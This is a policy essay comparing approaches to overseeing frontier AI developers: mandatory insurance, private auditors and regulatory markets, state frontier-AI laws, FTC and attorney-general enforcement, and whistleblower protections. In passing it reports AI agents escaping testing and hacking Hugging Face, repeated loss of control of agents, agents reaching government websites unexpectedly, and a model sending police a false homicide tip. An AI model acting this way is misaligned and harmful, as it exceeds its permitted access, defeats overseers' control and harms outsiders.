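An example with invented numbers shows both effects. A developer has $10 billion in assets and a 2% chance each year of causing $50 billion of harm. Spending $300 million a year on security would halve that chance and reduce expected harm by $500 million a year, so it would be worthwhile for society. But the developer can lose only its $10 billion, so the security would reduce its own expected losses by only $100 million a year, and it doesn't buy it. Now suppose the law requires the developer to insure the full $50 billion, and the premium equals the expected claims. The security would cut the annual premium from $1 billion to $500 million, so the developer buys it.

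If the insurer can't tell whether the security is in place, however, it has to charge the same premium either way, so the developer gains nothing from any precaution. It would skip one that cost only $50 million and halved the risk, even though it would have bought that precaution if it had no insurance. Insurance without good monitoring can therefore be worse than no insurance.

Trout expects insurance to add little where products injure their own buyers or the losses are small, because customers already push companies to be careful. He thinks it could help most with catastrophic accidents that hurt outsiders, where customers apply little pressure and people are worst at judging the risk. AI companies are young, many have venture capital funding, and he thinks their founders tend to be overconfident.

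### A narrow mandate and a single insurer

Developers are unlikely to buy this insurance voluntarily, because a company has little reason to insure against damages it could never pay anyway. Trout therefore wants Congress to require insurance, but only from a few major developers and only for the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies usually exclude. He thinks a broad, shallow mandate would work worse. He would also ban pure captives, insurers that a company owns and uses only to insure itself, because they put no outsider's money at risk.

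Trout would encourage the industry to form one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which its policyholders own. A single insurer would not need to undercut competitors. Each developer in a mutual would help pay for the others' accidents, so each would have a reason to want the others inspected properly. He also finds that insurance works best under rules that make one party pay regardless of fault, because the insurer then knows whose conduct to watch.

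Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, although he says it did not fund the paper. He also says he can't compare insurance in depth with licensing or direct supervision, so his paper is better evidence that an insurance mandate could improve on lawsuits alone than that it could replace a regulator.

Weil also wants compulsory insurance, but he relies on competition between insurers. An insurer that charges too little would lose money on claims, and one that charges too much would lose the client. One-year policies would cover the whole company, and the insurer would reassess the risk whenever the developer began a new frontier training run or decided to publish a model's weights. Insurers would charge more when they could not judge a system, so a developer could save money by being more open. Insurers have played a similar role before, when they inspected boilers, refused to cover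 aircraft that were unfit to fly, and in 1957 formed pools to cover nuclear reactors that had never melted down.

Competition drives out insurers that charge too little only if claims arrive fairly often. An insurer that charged half the right premium for a disaster with a 1% annual chance would have about a 90% chance of going ten years without paying out, and it would win clients from more careful insurers in the meantime. This favours Trout's single insurer for rare disasters and Weil's competing insurers for ordinary losses. But a single insurer would choose one approach to safety for everyone, which is Ball's objection to a single regulator.

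Weil accepts that no insurer could cover the worst cases. He cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and an AI catastrophe might cost as much. He would make insurers publish their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of risks that premiums don't reflect. He says officials could run the scheme without AI expertise, because they would only set a minimum level of cover and check that insurers were solvent. But a sensible minimum depends on how much harm a model could plausibly do, and experts disagree about that.

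### The warning from cyber insurance

Sceptics point to insurers' failures, some of which Trout collects from earlier work by Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz. Insurers have set prices too low to gain market share and failed to coordinate. Some have encouraged clients to avoid liability by ticking boxes or hiding information. A client that hides evidence may look safer to a court while becoming more dangerous.

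Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff apply this scepticism to AI in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), which draws lessons from cybersecurity. Past cyber losses are a poor guide to future ones because criminals adapt to defences. Frontier AI has the same problem, and the technology itself also changes every few months. Weil cites cyber insurance as an encouraging example because insurers sold it while they were still collecting data on losses. That shows that insurers are willing to cover a new risk, but not that their clients became safer.

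Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and underwriters at Lloyd's of London back policies for losses from chatbot errors. These losses are small and frequent, and they mostly fall on the buyer, so Trout would expect insurers to do least for safety in such cases.

### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose in *Regulatory Markets* that private companies do the regulating. They developed the idea for AI in 2019 because legislatures struggle to turn legal goals into technical requirements, and industry bodies that write technical standards end up making choices about values that elected governments should make. In a regulatory market, the government makes those choices and private regulators work out how to put them into practice.

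The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions that a bank's AI may approve, or a low accident rate for self-driving cars. It then licenses private regulators that can show they achieve it. Each AI company must hire a licensed regulator, which could write rules, inspect, and penalise violations. A regulator of banks, for example, might build software that continually samples transactions. The government audits the private regulators against the outcome and sets rules to keep competition between them fair. A private regulator could hold licences in several countries, which might let governments share its work without agreeing on every standard.

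Judging private regulators by their results works well for fraud because a bank has thousands of transactions to count. The risk of a catastrophe that hasn't happened is much harder to measure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one regulator leaves its client with a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year and another leaves its client with 5%. The worse regulator would still have a clean record after five years 77% of the time. The government would have to judge the regulators' methods instead, which takes the technical knowledge it was relying on them to provide. Hadfield and Clark don't claim that regulatory markets suit every case. Clark works at Anthropic, which would have to buy these services.

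### Ball's certificates and the federal draft

Hadfield and Clark would require companies to buy regulation, whereas *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball 2025) would make participation voluntary. A government commission would license several private bodies, and each would publish safety standards and audit the developers that joined it every year. A developer that met the standards would be protected from tort suits over harm done by people who misused its models. It would lose that protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The protection would not cover harm done by a developer's own model after escaping from testing, as in the Hugging Face breach.

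Ball would certify companies rather than individual models, because developers update models almost weekly and may eventually change them continuously. Certification would then cover internal models and the company's security, which a test of one product before release could miss.

The Great American AI Act, a June 2026 draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that led to their FRONTIER Act, would make private auditing compulsory. CAISI would leave NIST, get $100 million a year and license the IVOs. CAISI would also write rules on conflicts of interest, on how IVOs disclose their funding and on what every audit must cover. Bullock considers this better than Illinois's law, which requires only that auditors have "demonstrated competence" and follow accepted auditing practice, although the field has barely any accepted practice to follow.

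He also found a serious gap. CAISI could penalise a developer for failing to hire an auditor or for withholding records, but a developer that hired one and handed over its records might not have to act on the findings. The audit could still embarrass the company or help a plaintiff, but it wouldn't necessarily make a dangerous model safer.

### California's auditors

California became the first state to regulate AI auditors when Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 covers everyone who audits a company's compliance with state AI law. From January 2029 they must register with the state to do this work, and Newsom has ordered officials to open the register in 2027. Auditors can't review their own earlier work or have a financial interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their judgment. They also can't assign anyone to an audit who was materially responsible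 for its subject at that company in the past 12 months. They must keep their records for at least ten years.

SB 813 creates a higher grade of auditor, the IVO, which must show that it can assess an AI system's risks, but the law does not require developers to hire one. Under the text reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. An earlier version made certification a defence to liability, and a later draft presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care. As enacted, the law gives a developer little legal reason to pay for an audit, beyond the hope that a judge or jury will take it into account.

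The campaign group Fathom, where Ball was a fellow when he wrote his proposal, sponsored SB 813. The Business Software Alliance, one of the trade associations opposing it, argued that California was creating its own auditing system while national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both laws, which may reflect a wish for oversight, but the laws also require very little of it.

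Newsom then asked four outside experts, including Hadfield, how to strengthen the system. Their recommendations, published in November, would make independent testing compulsory. The IVOs would turn state safety standards into tests, assess models continually and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The state would set the standards and license the IVOs, so the plan resembles a regulatory market. The recommendations are not binding unless the legislature passes them.

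### A FINRA for AI

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a different private body, a self-regulatory organisation that the industry would fund and a public agency would supervise. His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes rules for American stockbrokers, inspects them and can fine or expel them, under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

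Under Hassabis's plan, independent technical experts would review AI models, and the body would develop tests for cyber and biological threats with government agencies and national laboratories. The industry would pay for staff and computing power, which would ease the staffing problem that limits CAISI. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella, who rarely agree, all praised the plan. Each would find it easier to accept a safety check that his competitors also faced, and an industry-funded body would give them more influence than an ordinary agency.

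The administration was considering a similar plan that month, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. An independent body would vet models and report to the SEC. The plan would have given more certainty to companies, which had complained that the government was improvising, as it had over Fable 5. Claims Journal could not establish how the body would be funded, what tests it would run, or what role the SEC would play in overseeing AI companies.

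The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on 29 September with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, was much looser. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. AP reported that Trump presented it as a way for the companies to police themselves. He called it morally binding, but it has no legal force. A company that dismissed its auditor over an unwelcome finding would break a promise to the president but not a law. It might still hesitate, since the public would probably notice, but the accord works only if the companies fear embarrassment or worry that Congress will act.

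| Scheme | Must developers take part? | Who oversees the auditors | What follows a bad audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets | Yes | Licensing government | The private regulator can penalise the company |
| Ball's certification | No | Government commission | The developer loses its protection from misuse suits |
| Great American AI Act draft | Yes | CAISI | Unclear |
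| California's SB 813 | No | State Government Operations Agency | No direct penalty, though a court may consider the audit |
| California's November recommendations | Yes, for large developers | State government | Regulators see the full findings and could order a shutdown in an emergency |
| White House accord | No | No body with legal power | No legal penalty |

### Who chooses the referee

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said California needed outside auditors because the industry could not "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Weil's main objection to these schemes is that the industry would still typically choose and pay its auditors. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that issued securities could shop among credit-rating agencies for a good rating, which put the agencies under pressure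 to be lenient. AI auditors would face the same pressure, and competition among them, which is supposed to improve auditing, would increase that pressure.

The pressure could be stronger in AI because there are so few frontier developers. A rating agency could afford to lose a client, but an auditor with only one or two could not. Even at a nonprofit, auditors face this pressure. Rif Saurous of METR, which investigated the Hugging Face breach, told California senators that auditors face "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories in order to keep working with them (CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*).

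Under SB 813, an auditor's pay can't depend on its findings. That prevents a developer from paying a bonus for a pass, but the developer can still hire a different auditor next year. Ball's scheme gives developers a reason to avoid the most lenient auditors, because if the government withdrew an auditor's licence, every company that auditor had certified would lose its legal protection. This works only if developers think the government will catch bad auditors.

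Weil doubts that it would. He argues that the government would need enough expertise to second-guess technical judgments and enough independence to resist powerful companies, and that a government with both would have much less reason to use private auditors. This slightly overstates the problem, because checking auditors takes fewer people than doing their work. If CAISI retested one model in five without revealing its choices beforehand, it could catch a persistently lenient auditor with a fraction of the staff needed to test every model. It would still need some first-rate specialists, so licensed auditors reduce the government's staffing problem but don't remove it.

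Publishing the results would also help, because an auditor that had publicly approved a model would have more to lose if the model later failed. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed that evaluators should see a developer's full risk report and its most capable models, then state in a published review whether they disagree with the company's conclusions. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) sets out the terms, which would stop evaluators from revealing confidential information but leave them mostly free to criticise.

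California's experts give the most direct reply. They say the state should consider assigning auditors to developers itself, so that developers could pay for audits without choosing the auditor. That would mostly stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor, but it would also weaken the competition that Hadfield and Clark count on to produce better tests. The state could restore some of that competition by giving more work to auditors whose findings held up when officials checked them. The system would then look a lot like a regulator that uses contractors, though it could still try several methods at once.

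Weil would have the insurer choose the auditor, since the insurer loses money if the audit is wrong. This arrangement is best for losses an insurer can pay. But Weil admits that in a catastrophe that would bankrupt the insurer too, the insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor.

### Private bodies with public power

A private body could also be too powerful. In *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Frazier (2026) points out that a FINRA for AI might decide whether a company could release a model that cost billions of dollars. American courts allow private bodies to help with regulation only if public officials keep the final authority. A private body needs more supervision the more it can impose on companies without their consent.

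FINRA itself has run into this limit. In a preliminary ruling in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* in 2024, a federal appeals court in Washington concluded that FINRA probably could not expel a broker through a fast procedure before the SEC had reviewed the case. The ruling matters for AI because expulsion can end a broker's business, just as a refused certificate could keep a frontier model off the market.

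Government supervision could turn a FINRA for AI from a fast alternative to a regulator into an extra layer of regulation. FINRA's predecessors had wide freedom in the 1930s, when the SEC's chairman, William O. Douglas, said that the government would keep its shotgun "behind the door". In 1975, after experience had exposed gaps in self-regulation, Congress gave the SEC more power to approve and change their rules. Frazier thinks that some of this was justified, but each new approval and appeal also made the private body slower and more like an agency.

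A private organisation that tests models and reports its findings raises far fewer constitutional doubts than one that can block a release. Under the FRONTIER Act, private auditors report a danger and the Commerce Secretary gives the order, so the coercive power stays with a public official. Ball's scheme is also less open to constitutional challenge, because joining is voluntary.

Frazier would divide the work among several small private bodies, each answering to an existing agency. A cybersecurity body might report to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and a biology body to the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISI would decide which models count as frontier models and set a minimum level of testing. An agency could block a model, but a private body could do so only after a prompt, independent review. Each agency would understand the harm it was looking for, and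 a mistake by one private body wouldn't affect the others.

The drawback is that a single frontier model has all of these abilities, so its developer might have to satisfy several bodies, each of which would need specialists from the same small pool. Frazier expects some companies to look for the most lenient body, so he wants a common minimum standard. Loss of control over a model is harder to assign to an agency, since none currently specializes in it.

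## The case for several agencies and state governments

Frazier would attach each private body to an existing agency. Others would leave most of the oversight itself to existing agencies and the states. They want Congress to fund and staff overseers that already have legal powers, instead of building one regulator that a single president could neglect or misuse.

### Why overlap can help

The political scientist Martin Landau defended duplication in government, which usually looks like waste, in his 1969 paper *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*. It begins with a flight he had taken on a plane with an impaired rudder, which landed safely because the pilot could compensate with other features of the aircraft. Landau concluded that an airliner is reliable because it is "a very redundant system". He saw the American constitution in the same way, with two legislative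 chambers, courts and states that can correct one another. Such a system can be more reliable than any of its parts, as long as a fault in one part does not spread to the others.

Suppose one overseer misses 30% of the serious problems at AI companies. If a second also misses 30%, for unrelated reasons, only 9% of the problems would escape both. A third like them would cut the figure to 2.7%.

The gain shrinks quickly if the overseers fail for the same reasons. Suppose both rely on the developer's paperwork, which leaves out the problem in 20% of cases. Each also independently overlooks one in eight of the other problems, so each still misses 30% overall. Together the two now miss 21%, and even ten overseers would miss 20%. If the overseers always overlook the same things, adding a second one doesn't help.

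One order from a president could stop several federal agencies at once. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* therefore argues that Congress should place some technical staff and enforcement power beyond the president's control. The title refers to graceful degradation, the engineering principle that a system should keep working when a part fails, as an airliner can land after losing an engine.

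### What overlap costs

When overseers' work overlaps, taxpayers may pay for the same work twice, and companies have to answer the same questions twice. In autumn 2026, OpenAI received subpoenas from California and the FTC about two weeks apart, both about security incidents. Adding overseers also raises the chance of a false accusation. If two overseers each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly accusing a careful company, the company has a 19% chance of facing at least one false accusation.

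Officials may also be less careful when they know another agency is checking too. If that raises each agency's failure rate from 30% to 55%, the two together miss about 30% of the problems, as many as one attentive agency would miss alone. Where responsibilities are unclear, nobody may look at all. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that an Anthropic model sent a false homicide tip to law enforcement in Philadelphia in October. Local police could regard this as a software fault, and a federal technology agency as a matter for the police.

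Companies may also look for the most lenient overseer, as the banks in Posner's example could by changing their charters. Frontier developers have less room to do this, because a state can usually apply its consumer laws to any company that sells to its residents, but they can still lobby for the overseer they prefer. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, OpenAI has proposed writing the leading state laws into federal law and then preempting the states.

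### Federal agencies and existing law

Sector regulators oversee AI by applying laws that mostly predate it. The Food and Drug Administration can ask for evidence that a diagnostic program works, and bank supervisors can ask how a lender tested the software that rejects loan applications. A new AI agency would have to learn what these officials already know about patients and borrowers.

The FTC can act against the developers themselves because the ban on unfair or deceptive practices covers most industries. It opened an investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it on 30 September, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. In October it sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. Engadget, citing a source who spoke to Axios, reports that the FTC asked for documents on security incidents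 and safeguards, marketing materials, and information about privacy policies. The agency also planned to seek testimony from top executives.

The marketing materials matter because a company that promises careful testing and doesn't do it may have deceived its customers, even if no law required the tests. But the FTC's power then depends partly on what a company has promised. To call a practice unfair, the agency has to show that it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers. It also usually can't fine a company for a first offence. Instead it obtains an order, and the company faces penalties if it breaks that order. When *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) was published, the agency had not said whether it had found any violations.

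The FTC may also be less independent than it looks. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, sits on the White House's AI task force, which Engadget describes as more concerned with American leadership in AI than with regulation. He may still pursue the case vigorously, but if he doesn't, the president's other appointees could not easily make up for it.

### State attorneys general

State governments answer to different politicians. Trump signed an order in 2025 aimed at blocking state AI safety laws, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, but Republican state officials have still gone to court. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that seven of the eight attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October are Republicans, and that Florida had already sued in June. In September a bipartisan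 group of attorneys general also asked Congress to regulate large AI models.

The eight suits are only partly independent. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states share the same counsel and that their complaints contain large identical passages. If the lawyers have misunderstood how ChatGPT works, all eight complaints will probably contain the mistake. But judges in eight states will consider the complaints separately, so some of the benefit of overlapping oversight remains. At least six states had previously hired outside law firms to sue technology companies, according to PYMNTS's *Eight States Bring Parallel Lawsuits Against OpenAI Over Safety Issues*. The hiring suggests that many attorneys general lack the staff to bring such cases alone.

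California's attorney general, the Democrat Rob Bonta, announced a separate investigation into the Hugging Face breach in September and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of that month. He sued the company on 16 November, four months after the breach. According to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicly reported 27 such incidents, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

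Bonta therefore learned something important that the public did not know. He says he learned little else, because OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI told the Associated Press (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026) that it had engaged constructively with his office, and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI company has found. No court has yet tested the allegations.

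The state is asking for civil penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If the court counted 80 incidents against each of the two OpenAI entities the state has sued, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI. The court could count violations differently, but the state is also seeking an order to change how the company tests its models, which would probably matter more than the penalties. It is also seeking any profits from the practices it calls dangerous.

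### The laws in California, New York and Illinois

Beyond applying general laws, three states have written duties specifically for frontier developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and assess those risks before releasing a new frontier model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from using models internally.

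Developers must report a critical safety incident to that office within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if the incident puts lives in imminent danger. SB 53 also protects whistleblowers. The attorney general enforces the law and can seek up to $1 million per violation.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The original bill differed markedly from California's law, but a March 2026 amendment aligned the two closely, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. New York still gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the law, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither state's law lets an injured person sue under it.

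Illinois built on both laws in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in the summer of 2026. It adds the independent audits whose vague standards Bullock criticised. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that all three laws share a core of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

These laws mostly leave developers to decide what safety requires. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains why a state might want that. Companies have much of the technical expertise. Legislators may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed if they wait. Disclosure produces evidence for better rules later. This is a reasonable strategy if dangers appear gradually and companies report them, but one very large accident early on would defeat it.

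The Hugging Face breach exposed a gap in California's reporting rules. The state said the breach did not meet SB 53's threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Under the law, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures somebody. The definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks the state should have adopted SB 1047, his earlier and broader bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the breach it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

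Disclosure is also in dispute. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports a claim by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI released its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control. Bonta's suit relies on much older laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. These broad laws let California act on an incident that its specialised law had missed, which is the kind of overlap Landau had in mind.

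Overlap between state laws may help less, because the states are copying one another. Knapp welcomes the copying, and it does make compliance cheaper. But if New York and Illinois adopt California's definitions, an incident that falls outside one law will probably fall outside all three. Similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts could extend the gap to those states.

### Britain's existing regulators

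In a 2023 white paper, the British government decided against a new AI regulator and set out five principles, including safety, transparency and fairness, for existing regulators to apply in their own fields. It gave them no new legal powers to do so. The regulators for communications, data protection, competition and finance coordinate through a standing forum.

In early 2026, two UK regulators responded to sexual images that people had made with Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Ofcom, the communications regulator, opened an investigation into the social network X in January, and the data protection regulator began its own in February. Each could apply a different law to the same scandal. But Ofcom said it could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating the images because of the way the Online Safety Act treats chatbots. MPs who want a single regulator can point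 to gaps like this one, but a new regulator would have the same gap unless Parliament also changed the law.

### Technical staff for Congress and the states

Few attorneys general or members of Congress employ anyone who could check a developer's technical claims. Asterisk suggests restoring the Office of Technology Assessment, which gave Congress nonpartisan scientific advice from 1972 until Congress stopped funding it in 1995. Its board had equal numbers of members from both parties. The R Street Institute, which opposes much AI regulation, supports reviving it, and Ben Ray Luján and the North Carolina Republican Thom Tillis have introduced a bill to do so. The office would help Congress write better laws and question witnesses, but it could not replace an inspector because its job would be to advise.

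A more ambitious proposal in the same essay would give state attorneys general, state regulators and courts a shared team of technical experts. Congress would fund the team and protect it by statute, so that a new administration could not easily disband it. It would be based at the FTC, which has had an Office of Technology since 2023. Technical specialists are scarce, and sharing them would reduce the number needed. Hiring four for every state would take 200 people, while a pool of 40 could assign ten to each of four large cases at once.

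The drawback of a shared team is that if its experts wrongly conclude that a safeguard works, every state that relies on them may drop its case. That is still better than having every state rely on the developer's own account, since the developer has more reason to mislead. The larger obstacle is political. The essay concedes that the plan would probably need a Democratic president and at least one Democratic chamber of Congress, which rules it out until 2029 at the earliest.

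### Who examines the model itself

Sector agencies see what AI does in their own fields, but none of them has the job of examining a frontier model before it reaches all of those fields at once. If one flaw caused 40 accidents spread evenly across ten sectors, each agency would see four and could mistake them for bad luck, while someone who saw all 40 would probably suspect the model.

Internal deployment is even harder to oversee, because a model that nobody outside the company uses belongs to no sector. In September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had unexpectedly interacted with SEC and Census Bureau websites, though it said they had reached only public information. The SEC regulates securities markets, so it had no reason to be watching OpenAI's tests.

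As supporters can reply, the new state laws apply to developers directly and require them to report on internal use, but state officials will mostly be reading what developers choose to write. Singer and colleagues accept that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The state will have to compete for people who can do this work. One member of the group that wrote *Trust but Verify* now works for California's Office of Emergency Services. Another has joined Anthropic, and Ball, who advised the group, has joined OpenAI.

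Having several overseers therefore protects well against a federal government that stops enforcing the law, but much less well against a danger that appears before release. Adding lawyers or states would not fix that weakness, because somebody still has to test the models. CAISI does some testing, but it has no power to act on what it finds, and the agencies with that power mostly cannot run the tests. Congress could make testing compulsory and require CAISI to share the results with the FTC and the states. CAISI would then do much of a dedicated regulator's work, while several other bodies decided how to respond to its findings.

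## The case for the press and whistleblowers

Attorneys general, judges and regulators can act only on what they know, and sometimes they first learn of a problem from an employee or a newspaper. Employees and reporters can also expose problems without a new statute or budget, even under a government that has stopped enforcing the law.

Oversight by the press and whistleblowers works in three steps. First, someone discovers a problem, often an employee but sometimes an outside researcher or a competitor. A journalist then checks the claim by reading documents, finding a second source and asking the company for its side. Finally, someone has to act on the published story for the company to face consequences. Customers can leave, staff can resign, investors can sell, and officials or plaintiffs' lawyers can use the story as a lead. A company that fears these reactions has a reason to behave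 better even before a reporter contacts it.

The second step usually fails first when nobody outside the company can check the claim. A reporter can read a contract but can't test an unreleased model. If an engineer says the model is dangerous and the company denies it, the newspaper can print both statements, but readers have to guess which is true. Even a dispute over one person's job can be impossible to settle from outside. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said her objections had nothing to do with the firing and gave another reason, which she denies.

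### Who uncovers corporate fraud

The best evidence on who exposes corporate wrongdoing comes from financial fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) started with 2,171 shareholder class actions brought between 1996 and 2004. It kept only cases against American companies with at least $750 million in assets, then dropped weak cases, including those that judges dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million. This left 216 alleged frauds, including Enron and WorldCom. Nearly all such cases settle without an admission of guilt, so some may have been gross negligence or honest mistakes.

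To work out who first exposed each fraud, the researchers searched news archives, which returned about 800 articles per case on average. For Enron, they credited the Texas edition of The Wall Street Journal rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee the media called the whistleblower. They then checked share prices around the dates they had chosen and found an average fall of about 20% within two days, which suggests they had usually picked the right moment.

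The companies' own boards and managers revealed 64 of the frauds. The table shows who exposed most of the other 152, next to the figures from the study's first version, by Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007).

| Who exposed the fraud | 2007 version | 2009 version |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 19% | 17% |
| Industry regulators | 16% | 13% |
| News media | 14% | 13% |
| Auditors | 14% | 10% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | 6% | 7% |

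In the 2009 version of their study, Dyck and colleagues found that short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, exposed 15% of the frauds, and financial analysts 14%. Giving more weight to frauds with larger fines and settlements raised the media's share to 24%. Journalists have a reason to chase the biggest cases, since those who broke a fraud story were more likely than colleagues at the same publication to move to a better job. Some of the media's share may belong to employees, because a reporter can hide that someone inside the company tipped them off.

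These are shares of the frauds that came to light. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (2023), by the same economists, estimates how many stay hidden. When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after the Enron scandal, its former clients came under unusually close scrutiny, which exposed frauds that had started earlier. By comparing this with the normal rate of exposure, the economists concluded that at most about a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times. In Shavell's model, if the chance of a lawsuit were that low, a court would have to award three times the harm to make up for it.

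These results probably apply only partly to AI. Short sellers, analysts and industry regulators together exposed about two-fifths of the 152 frauds. Short sellers and analysts have no publicly traded shares to follow at a privately held AI developer, and the United States has no dedicated AI regulator. Employees and reporters would have to make up for their absence, and their job would be harder because a warning about a model is often a prediction, while a fraud is a false statement about something that has already happened.

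The study also casts doubt on whether legal protection is enough to encourage whistleblowers. Under the False Claims Act, a person who reports a fraud against the federal government can receive 15% to 30% of the money recovered. The government pays for much of American health care, and employees exposed 41% of the frauds in that industry, compared with 14% elsewhere. Successful claimants in the sample received $46.7 million on average. By contrast, Dyck and colleagues found no sign that employees exposed more frauds after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protected them from retaliation. Their sample ends in 2004, so the law had little time to work. But employees may also have doubted the protection, since 82% of those who gave their names said that their employer had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties.

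### What stories about AI companies have changed

The clearest success concerned OpenAI's contracts with departing staff. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, even though this put nearly $2 million of his vested equity (shares or similar rights he had already earned) at risk. Vox reported on the agreements that May. The coverage led OpenAI to back down at a time when the law offered Kokotajlo little protection.

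In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a "right to warn" the public. They wrote that ordinary whistleblower law was insufficient because it focuses on illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, the controversy helped persuade lawmakers that a new law was needed and led to the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. Whistleblowers also complained to the SEC. *The Urgent Case for the AI Whistleblower Protections*, by Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, a law firm that represents whistleblowers and supports the bill, lists their allegations, including that OpenAI required staff to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.

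This story was unusually effective because a reporter could read the agreements, they affected researchers whom OpenAI needed to keep, and changing them cost the company little, whereas slowing down a product costs much more. Staff also told the press they were concerned that OpenAI had rushed its testing of GPT-4o, as Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* recounts. OpenAI kept the model available anyway, but the families now suing the company make a similar complaint, so this kind of reporting may still have an effect through the courts.

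Reporting in 2026 on whether companies should have released particular models has had less visible results. Readers who followed the Fable 5 suspension in June could not judge whether it had been necessary, because officials lifted it and never explained what had changed. Stories about OpenAI's Astra models had a firmer basis, since anyone can check the Midas Project's claim about missing risk assessments against the company's website. Even so, when California sued OpenAI in November, it was responding to the Hugging Face breach, which the two companies had disclosed themselves.

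The public resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, attracted far more attention in September. He cited possible existential threats from AI, and lawmakers took notice. But according to Financial Express' *Trump’s ‘next oil’ boom targeted in new US bill* (2026), the only AI-related bill scheduled for a House vote the following week concerned the electricity costs of data centres. It passed 417 to 3. Members had introduced it in June, so Coxon's resignation did not prompt it. Trump has called fears about AI a hoax.

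### What the law protects

No single federal law protects all whistleblowers in private companies. Congress has passed laws for particular fields, such as nuclear energy in 1978. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but only from federal employees. Most state laws protect only reports of illegal conduct, though Sayidali and colleagues name New York as an exception. California's SB 53 protects safety warnings only if the danger meets the law's high threshold for a catastrophe. An engineer who expected a model to help criminals rob thousands of pensioners might not qualify for protection.

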